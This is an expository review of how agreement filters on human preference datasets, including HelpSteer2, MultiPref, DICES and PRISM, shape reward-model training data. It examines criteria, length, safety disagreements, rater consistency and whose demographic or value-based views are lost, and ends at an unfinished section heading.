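Annotators agreed most about correctness at every stage. The filter tested only helpfulness, but helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated in HelpSteer2, at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy now matters more to how helpful a response seems.

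The filter generally raised agreement more on the other criteria that correlate more strongly with helpfulness. Agreement rose by 0.078 on correctness but only about 0.01 on verbosity and complexity. The filter therefore probably removed more prompts where only some people saw a serious error than prompts where people found a response too long. Differences of taste may rarely produce a gap of more than two points on a five-point scale.

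The low kappas for coherence, complexity and verbosity partly reflect how little the responses varied on these criteria. Weighted kappa compares the squared gap between two annotators' ratings of the same response with the squared gap between two ratings picked at random. If responses hardly differ on a criterion, random ratings are also close together, and kappa is low even when annotators nearly agree. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points against 1.27 for correctness. The published kappas and standard deviations imply that two annotators typically differed by roughly 0.8 to 1 point on all five criteria. The gap wasn't much larger for verbosity than for correctness, but the responses varied less in verbosity, so a similar amount of disagreement obscured more of the difference between them.

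Two annotators can also give a response the same verbosity score and disagree about whether it should be that long. The correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness is therefore consistent with nobody caring about length, but also with half the annotators preferring long answers and the other half short ones.

Agreement varies with the subject as well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of sixteen. Fleiss's kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.428 overall. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

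All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs. If chance agreement is 50%, which fits the overall figures, a unanimity filter would keep about 63% of the law pairs and 51% of the arts pairs. Filtering a dataset with equal numbers of each would leave it 55% law and 45% arts. This shift toward law is expected, but it is much smaller than the shift in the theoretical example with 95/5 and 70/30 splits, where the share of taste pairs fell from 50% to 30%. Topic is only a rough guide to criterion, though, since experts can disagree about the facts in an arts report and about the prose in a legal one.

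### Preference strength as a proxy for criterion

HelpSteer2-Preference links preference strength to criteria by design. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and defined each level of strength by the kind of difference that could justify it.

| Strength | Differences that justify it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | Minor differences in clarity or formatting, or personal preference, when both responses are equal in correctness and instruction following |
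| Better | One response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, or both are correct and one is clearer or better formatted |
| Much better | One response is correct and the other isn't, one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |

The levels overlap, since annotators can also choose "much better" for a large difference in readability. But they should never choose only "slightly better" for a difference in correctness, and "slightly better" is the only level whose definition mentions personal preference.

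Nvidia's zero rule removes only pairs whose three retained votes are all "slightly better". If the annotators followed the guidelines, all three had judged the responses in each of these pairs equally correct. Their preferences in the 22% of pairs that the rule removed, about 2,000, would then have depended on minor differences of style or on taste.

About 3,000 pairs with an overall verdict of "slightly better" stayed in the data. The zero rule therefore removed roughly two in five of the pairs with mild or balanced verdicts and none with stronger verdicts.

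Annotators seem to have used the scale as intended. The overall preference between two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness scores, and for 93.4% of the strongest preferences, the scores differed by three or four points. Shared taste also affected preferences, since annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

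A rule that drops weak preferences would remove those shared tastes too. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, quotes Anthropic's 2022 rule of including only comparisons with "a preference stronger than the weakest available". On HelpSteer2-Preference, this rule would remove every "slightly better" pair, or 43% of the pairs left after Nvidia's own filters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, keeping only the "much better" judgments left 291 of 821 usable judgments.

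Anthropic's rule doesn't necessarily filter out differences of taste, because Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, didn't define preference strength by criterion. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), who re-annotated part of Anthropic's data, report in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* that the original protocol left annotators to judge for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless. A weak preference in that data could therefore mean a small difference in accuracy.

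Annotators' use of the scale also varies. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues tied strength more explicitly to helpfulness scores, and "much better" required a gap of at least two points. Verdicts on the general, science and programming pairs clustered around "better" on both sides, while verdicts on the multilingual pairs clustered around zero, as they had in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three groups, may have trained them to give firmer judgments than the vendor for the multilingual pairs did. But Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, so that can't be the whole explanation. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would make responses harder to tell apart. Either way, the share of the data that a filter on strength removes depends on annotators' habits and the difficulty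 of the prompts.

### The reasons annotators wrote down

HelpSteer2-Preference also includes annotators' written explanations for their choices, which average nearly 500 characters. Wang and colleagues counted the explanations that contained keywords for each criterion, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness. They also had a language model classify whether each explanation discussed the criterion. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper, also by Wang and colleagues, reports very different keyword counts for the same dataset and keyword lists.

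| Criterion | Keyword count, 2024 paper | Language model's classification, 2024 paper | Keyword count, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

The two keyword counts can't both be right as described. The 2024 count covers one explanation per pair and the 2025 count seems to cover all of them, but explanations average about the same length in both sets. The difference in sample therefore can't explain the nineteenfold gap on coherence.

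For correctness, the 2025 figure is much closer to the language model's and more believable. The 2025 list includes "correct", "complete" and "information", which are hard to avoid when explaining why one answer is better than another. For coherence, the 2025 count is more than double the language model's figure, perhaps because the list includes common words such as "clear", "list" and "direct". Among the four specific criteria, correctness ranks first and complexity last in all three columns, but the order of coherence and verbosity varies.

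Correctness is also broader here than factual accuracy, because the language model classified explanations by whether they discussed "correctness or completeness". When Wang and colleagues had it look for narrower qualities, 63.7% of explanations discussed how informative the responses were and only 16.0% discussed how truthful they were. Much of what is labeled correctness in these records is therefore about how much useful information an answer contains.

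Only 5.9% of explanations discussed any of ten stylistic qualities, including friendliness, humor, empathy and persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that annotators focus on the substance of the responses. If they are right, the guidelines kept many preferences about tone out of the data before any filtering.

### What contested pairs contain

The written reasons in the 2024 analysis come from annotators whose vote matched the overall verdict. Annotators could not vote zero, so there are no explanations for pairs with a zero verdict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the contested pairs. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously released only combined labels.

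MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four votes each, and its annotators marked preferences as slight or significant. From HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 pairs, including those that Nvidia had dropped for high disagreement. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between that person's two helpfulness scores and treated a one-point difference as slight.

A pair counts as contested here if annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This covers 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. But strong disagreement, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, is more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

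Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences, the kind Nvidia's zero rule targets, lowers these percentages and probably removes many disputes about taste, so Zhang and colleagues' results describe the stronger disagreements.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers studied 100 random contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of them then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so these three researchers disagreed fairly often about the causes.

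| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which one response describes and the other acts out | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
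| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capability | Whether to attempt a sum with garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| One complies, one refuses | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, differently | Two ways to reject the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
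| Errors | A flawed answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. The exact percentages may be imprecise, because nearly all of them are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the samples of 50. If so, the 38% for verbosity in MultiPref could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%, and the gap between the two datasets on errors could be chance.

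Yeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Anthropic's data. Three annotators relabelled 160 pairs, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explained their choices. The researchers traced 37% of disagreements to different thresholds for the same criteria, 29% to different criteria, 28% to highly subjective questions, such as requests for travel tips, and only 2% to mislabelling.

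Mislabelling was far more common among pairs whose original label contradicted all eight high-scoring reward models that Yeh and colleagues used as a check. When at least two of the three annotators also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to human mistakes. In this data, disagreement between people was a poor sign of a labelling mistake, much less reliable than rejection of the label by both people and several models.

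Errors in the responses still contribute to disagreement over contested pairs. Yeh and colleagues' 2% counts annotators' own mistakes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 14% and 24% count pairs in which mistakes in the responses helped divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues explain that errors can be hard to detect and that people can weigh their importance differently.

An agreement filter therefore keeps pairs with errors that every retained annotator noticed and took seriously, and removes many pairs with subtler errors. Wang and colleagues excluded prompts with code from HelpSteer2 because its general annotators lacked programming expertise. For HelpSteer3-Preference they recruited specialists, such as people with science degrees for the science pairs, which should help more annotators notice difficult errors. Correctness survives filtering, but the remaining examples probably overrepresent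 mistakes that are easy to see.

### Length

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets Zhang and colleagues studied. About 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs are contested at least partly because of length (calculated by multiplying their figures). Removing every contested pair would remove all of these.

Nvidia's guidelines also limit the influence of length. In 2024, annotators who thought two responses were otherwise tied had to choose the shorter one as "slightly better". Under the 2025 guidelines, length should normally have no direct effect on the ranking, because a good response can be short or long. Annotators were to penalise irrelevant padding under clarity and missing information under completeness. Length by itself could decide a pair only as a tie-breaker, and filters are most likely to remove preferences that slight.

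Length can still have an effect through the other criteria. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyze explanations and found that 63.7% discussed informativeness, against 19.7% for concision. The 2024 guidelines illustrate "slightly better" with two answers about photosynthesis. The longer answer, which has numbered stages and bullet points, wins because of its style, formatting and additional facts. An annotator who follows this example will often choose the longer response without giving length as the reason.

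Filtering could strengthen that tendency. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found annotators favor longer responses on average, though individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. If 70% of people prefer the longer of two answers, a unanimity filter would discard most such pairs and exaggerate the majority in the rest. Comparisons involving length would then be less common in the data, but the majority's preference in them would look nearly universal. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score is only 0.08, so the effect there may be small.

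### Safety

The evidence on safety is harder to interpret because the datasets treat it differently. In MultiPref, refusals over safety contributed to 16% of the sampled disagreements, and 20% involved two responses that both refused but in different ways. People may agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with a request but disagree about whether it should explain itself, offer advice or criticise the user. An agreement filter would remove many of these judgments about how to refuse.

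In HelpSteer2, both of those figures are 0%, but its annotators had little unsafe material to judge. Wang and colleagues told them to flag unsafe content, and for HelpSteer3 they removed potentially unsafe tasks by automated and manual checks. The votes in these datasets therefore show little about whether annotators agreed about safety.

Agreement about safety can be misleading in Anthropic's data, which has separate helpful and harmless parts. Yeh and colleagues' annotators agreed more on the harmless part, but the researchers attribute some of this to the frequent use of "both are bad", an option that ordinary comparison pairs don't offer. A forced choice between two bad responses doesn't record that shared judgment and may be close to random. The eight reward models also agreed less often with the original labels on the harmless part. At most three of the eight agreed with the label on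 39% of the harmless pairs, compared with 21% of the helpful pairs.

Language models also disagree about safety when they act as annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a dataset about the safety of chatbot responses, even when the models came from the same family. Earlier studies found that people disagree more than models do on safety tasks, so the rate for human annotators is probably higher. These labels are for individual responses, however, and comparing two responses can be easier if one is plainly harmful and the other isn't.

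Removing safety pairs doesn't necessarily make a reward model worse at judging safety. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark whose safety category compares refusals with compliance. On that category, the version trained on HelpSteer2 chose the right response 92.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on Anthropic's data, which includes the harmless pairs. The difference may reflect the quality of Anthropic's labels or what Llama 3 had learned before preference training. Because the benchmark items have agreed answers, the scores also don't measure how well either version handles the disputed refusals in MultiPref.

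### How much disagreement is one person's inconsistency

Some disagreement may come from people who would change their own answer if asked again. The best recent evidence is the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which participants chose the same side again 68% of the time.

The test covered only 29 slight preferences and 46 strong ones. The true repeat rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 75%, and the difference in repeat rates between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" on the second visit, which the researchers would have counted as a failure to repeat, so fewer than 32% of the judgments may have switched sides. But participants may have remembered some of their first choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

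The test also can't show what share of disagreement between people is noise. If people shared the same preferences and varied only at random, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves, whereas stable differences would make them agree with themselves more often. Researchers would need both rates for the same pairs. In this study, each participant was the only person who judged responses to their own past questions, some of which drew on their personal memories.

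MultiPref's annotators scored each response on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, picked a winner from the scores whenever one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. They then compared that winner with a rater's overall choice, leaving out ties.

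The two conflicted in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons with the rater's own scores, but in 28.8% with the other raters' average scores. Averaging wasn't the cause, because Pan and colleagues found a similar gap with a single other rater's scores.

Raters' choices were thus consistent with their own scores, and raters disagreed largely because they scored the same text differently. They may have stable but different standards for what is helpful or harmless. Alternatively, a rater who already prefers a response may score it higher on everything, which would produce the 0.6% even without careful assessment of each criterion. The finding also provides little information about trade-offs, because the method picks no winner when each response is better on a different criterion. Still, it is evidence against contested votes being mostly careless clicks, since careless overall choices should conflict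 with the rater's own scores more often.

### Comparing kept pairs with removed ones

The annotation records describe either the pairs that filters keep or the pairs on which people disagree, and few studies compare kept and removed pairs directly. For HelpSteer2, the closest comparison uses two separate analyses. In one, a language model classified annotators' explanations for pairs that passed Nvidia's filters. In the other, Zhang and colleagues identified the causes of disagreement in contested pairs.

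| Criterion | Explanations for kept pairs that discuss it | Contested pairs where it was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, or errors | 61.4% | 24% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 44% |
| Coherence, or format | 30.3% | 32% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 10% |

The contrast is consistent with filtering that kept correctness and removed disputes about length, but the two columns measure different things. An explanation can mention correctness even when correctness didn't decide the choice. For instance, the model explanation for the photosynthesis pair mentions that both responses are correct, then gives style as the reason for preferring one. The 61.4% therefore overstates how often correctness settled a pair. The verbosity result also depends on the method, since the 2025 keyword count found verbosity in 46.5% of explanations, and the contrast disappears if that figure replaces 23.6%.

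*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a human check of what its model-based filter kept and changed, but it doesn't sort pairs by criterion. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 69% and 57% for a filter that used a weaker reward model. The developers conclude that their filter corrects labels that contradict human judgment and doesn't merely impose the models' preferences. This is good evidence that the filter finds wrong labels. But the test assumes that each pair has one human judgment to match, so it can't show whether the filter also reversed some legitimate minority judgments about length or tone.

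Researchers could make a more direct comparison using Nvidia's full set of explanations for HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 24,698 entries and includes pairs whose votes average zero. They could run the same classifier over the explanations for those pairs and for the pairs that passed the filter, and count how often each criterion decided the choice.

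## Whose judgments are lost, from studies of raters

Agreement filtering removes minority judgments by design. It removes a social group's views only if group membership predicts how people vote. If different people are in the minority on different pairs, everyone loses some votes, but no group loses more than its share.

Suppose 20% of annotators belong to group B and the rest to group A. Three annotators judge each pair, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If 30% of each group prefers the less popular response, group B casts 20% of the votes both before and after filtering. If instead 10% of group A and 70% of group B prefer it, group B's share of the votes falls from 20% to 9%, and about 98% of the surviving labels go to the response that most of group B did not prefer.

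To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know who cast each vote and something about the voters. Few preference datasets record both, so much of the evidence comes from studies in which people rated single texts for safety, toxicity or emotion. Those findings may not fully apply to comparison pairs, because two people who disagree about whether a text is toxic can still agree about which of two texts is more toxic.

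### How well majority labels represent annotators

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined eight yes-or-no labelling tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For each text, they took the label that at least half of its annotators chose, then calculated Cohen's kappa between these majority labels and each annotator's own labels.

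For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, kappa with the majority label was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators, and for sentiment it was similarly low for about a third of 1,481 annotators. These figures probably overstate agreement with the majority label, since each text had only three or four annotators on average and each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the low scores may come from careless work.

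The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' backgrounds. Average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences by gender and politics were not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator has about a 55% chance of agreeing with the majority more often than a randomly chosen Black annotator does. The gap may also be less certain than it looks, because the published test implies about 2,390 observations but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the test may have counted some people more than once.

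### Group differences in judgments of safety

Three to five votes per item are too few to show how groups differ on that item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected 104 per conversation. They recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity, but the actual groups were uneven in size. They later removed 19 raters for poor work. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's verdict on the conversation was "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

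Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, highlight one conversation from this set. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. If a developer drew three of the Black raters at random, a majority of the three would call the conversation unsafe 79% of the time, compared with 29% for three of the White raters.

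Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and differences across the whole dataset are less clear. They combined the 350 conversations with 990 others that US and Indian raters had judged, and estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the rest constant. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either gender to rate one safe. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but their main text and a figure caption disagree about its direction.

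*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the 350 conversations to measure how far groups of raters share a view. The researchers divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and a higher ratio means that they agree more with one another. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can handle any number of raters.

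| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The ratios were not significant for men overall, women overall, or any age group. Among the race-and-gender groups, only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one.

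Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, as did White women, so neither group had a shared view for a filter to remove. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, had an alpha of 0.238. The researchers caution that alpha may overstate disagreement in data like these, where "safe" votes greatly outnumber "unsafe" ones.

### How large the differences are in a broader survey

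In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to collect ratings for training models. Each participant rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering, so the material was more provocative than most preference data.

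The ratings for a response varied in 85.3% of cases. The researchers counted any difference, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so this figure does not imply near-universal conflict. With three raters per response, close to the survey's average of 3.1, the ratings would vary about 85% of the time even if just over half of all people chose the same point on the scale. The figure is therefore not comparable with the shares of contested pairs in MultiPref (39%) and HelpSteer2 (24%).

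Ali and colleagues then estimated how ratings differed by gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Their percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in odds. On that assumption, the last column of the table shows what share of the other group would reach a given rating level if 50% of the reference group would reach it.

| Group and reference group | Quality rated | Reported difference | Share reaching a level that 50% of the reference group reach |
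|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
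| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

These seven differences were the only significant ones among 20 combinations of rater characteristic and rated quality, where chance alone would produce about one. Group membership therefore predicts ratings, though modestly. Helpfulness, the quality closest to what general preference datasets measure, varied only with age.

Some of these differences could disappear when raters compare two responses. If men rate every response as less toxic than women do by the same small amount, both groups will still pick the same response as the less toxic one. Removing contested pairs would remove the groups' differing views only where they rank responses differently, and ratings of single responses by different people can't show how often that happens.

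People within each group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White participants and 0.33 among conservatives. A panel of only women would still produce many contested items, and a filter would discard some women's votes because they disagreed with other women's.

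### Preferences between chatbots

In the PRISM study, people rated several responses to the same prompt, which is closer to the way preference data works. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because the prompts were their own, the dataset rarely shows two people judging the same pair.

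Before the conversations, participants rated how important various chatbot qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants therefore agreed more about the importance of facts than about the importance of a chatbot's values. This fits the idea that removing contested pairs favors correctness, although people who all care about facts may still disagree about which answer is correct.

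The ranking of models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings of the top ten models, so some of the regional shifts are probably noise.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a narrow group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people, found the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well other people liked it. In the US sample, the population as a whole tended to like the models chosen by all-male panels less than those chosen by representative panels.

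Panels of White participants made choices that suited the US population as a whole slightly better than those of representative panels, but left non-White participants worse off. A developer who checked only the average rating would have seen an improvement. Agreement filtering could have a similar effect if it repeatedly removed the votes of one group, since the remaining votes would resemble those of a narrower panel.

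No single model would have satisfied most people, though. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% if participants had picked at random.

### Past ratings predict votes better than demographics

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict people's ratings and measured how much its predictions improved when it was given their demographic details or examples of their earlier ratings. They tested it on people whose ratings were not used in training.

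Earlier ratings significantly improved the predictions on all four large datasets, including DICES. Demographic details generally added little, except in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor, as one would expect with political questions.

The researchers also wrote short descriptions of raters' values, based on their earlier ratings, and grouped raters with similar values into clusters. On DICES, two clusters captured 60% of the information that a rater's full set of examples provided. With eight clusters, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each rater. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the most informative demographic grouping did.

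Many raters seem to share stable outlooks that cut across race, gender and age. An agreement filter could remove a minority outlook from a dataset while every demographic group kept its share of the votes. A developer who audited the dataset only by demographics would miss this loss.

### Removing annotators who disagree

Most filters remove individual items, but HelpSteer2 also excluded annotators with consistently low agreement. It excluded half of all annotations in total, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many this rule removed.

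A rule that filters annotators by their overall agreement with the majority can fail to distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual tastes. Suppose half of the pairs depend on correctness and half on taste. Someone who clicks at random matches the majority on 50% of each kind. The careful annotator might match it on 90% of the correctness pairs and 10% of the taste pairs, which also averages 50%.

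Expertise can have the same effect. Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts saw a problem that the majority didn't in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, roughly the balance the researchers aimed for in choosing the sample, kappa between the experts and the majority is only about 0.32. An expert who joined the pool anonymously could therefore look like a poor rater.

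### Telling careless raters from dissenters

The safest approach in these studies is to treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely at a rater's answers. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked unusually quickly or slowly. They then read each flagged rater's answers and removed only the 31 whose pattern of answers still looked unreliable. This takes time, and it is harder with around 1,000 annotators who each see different items, as in HelpSteer2.

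Other checks do not measure agreement between raters. The extended version of Ali and colleagues' paper (2025) describes two questions that told participants which answer to select, a five-minute minimum for a survey meant to take fifteen, and a search for people who gave the same rating on all five scales. These checks removed about 25% of the people recruited. They do not penalise an unusual opinion in itself, so a careful rater who disagreed with the others would normally pass.

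Removing raters for how they behave can still change the makeup of the pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters mainly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. By their published counts, they removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. They also removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. The numbers are small, and the men may have been less careful, but the pool went from almost evenly split by gender to 57 women and 47 men.

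Identical answers are also ambiguous evidence of carelessness. A rater who believes that offensive chatbot replies do no harm would mark nearly every conversation safe, and so would someone clicking through quickly without reading. The time spent on each conversation helps to distinguish them, but a quick reader with firm views could still look careless on both measures.

A better sign of principled dissent is a pattern in the ratings. People who share an outlook agree with one another more than with the majority, while people who click at random don't. The ratio in *GRASP* detects this difference, but only for groups that the researchers have thought to define. Sorensen and colleagues' method doesn't need defined groups, because it tests whether a person's earlier ratings help predict later ones. But someone who always clicks "safe" is also very predictable, so a developer would have to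 check that the person's answers change with the content.

These methods need many ratings from each person and don't settle every case. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues say much the same about distinguishing "good" from "bad" disagreement.

### Disagreement that never arises

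Filters can remove only the disagreement that annotators express, which depends on who the annotators are and what they see. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States and were fluent in English. Wang and colleagues removed prompts in other languages because they did not expect the annotators to understand them.

*GRASP* provides evidence that a rater pool from one region can miss the judgments of people elsewhere. Besides DICES, it analyzes 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. In six of the eight world regions, people agreed with others from their region significantly more than with outsiders. The ratio of agreement within the region to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. It was close to 1 for the regions around India and China.

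Alpha was 0.143 among North American raters and 0.110 between them and raters from other regions. A developer who recruits only North Americans will therefore see somewhat more agreement, and a filter will keep more pairs. Some of those extra pairs would be contested in a more international pool, but the developer's data won't include that disagreement.

Recruiting a wider range of annotators isn't enough if the responses they compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can't express that difference.

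To measure how much people differ, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers selected three to represent opposing values and a balance between them, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal security against self-expression. The fourth was a default reply from Meta's Llama model. Preferences centered on the balanced responses, but a substantial share of people in every country clearly leaned towards each combination of values. Even raters from one country thus hold a wide range of views, which show in their choices if the responses differ on those values.

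Ordinary model responses often don't express the values people prefer. In one study, researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and the values in the models' English replies matched 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four responses independently, the method developers usually use, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values, which emphasise security, 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

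They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study how people disagree on a single prompt. Researchers can also study whether the same person dissents consistently across many prompts, because the median annotator took part in 26 conversations.

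An agreement filter also removes more pairs when the responses are more varied. If annotators split evenly between a religious reply and a secular one, a panel of three is unanimous only 25% of the time. A developer who adopted this way of generating responses but kept a unanimity filter would discard three quarters of the pairs that compare such replies.

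## What training experiments show when contested pairs are dropped or kept

A developer can test a filter by training one reward model on the filtered data and another on the full data, then comparing them. Most published experiments of this kind favor filtering. But they test mainly on pairs with a clear winner, which can't show how much worse a model does on contested pairs. The main experiment that points the other way also has a problem, because its strictest filter left very little training data.

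### Putting contested pairs back into Nvidia's data

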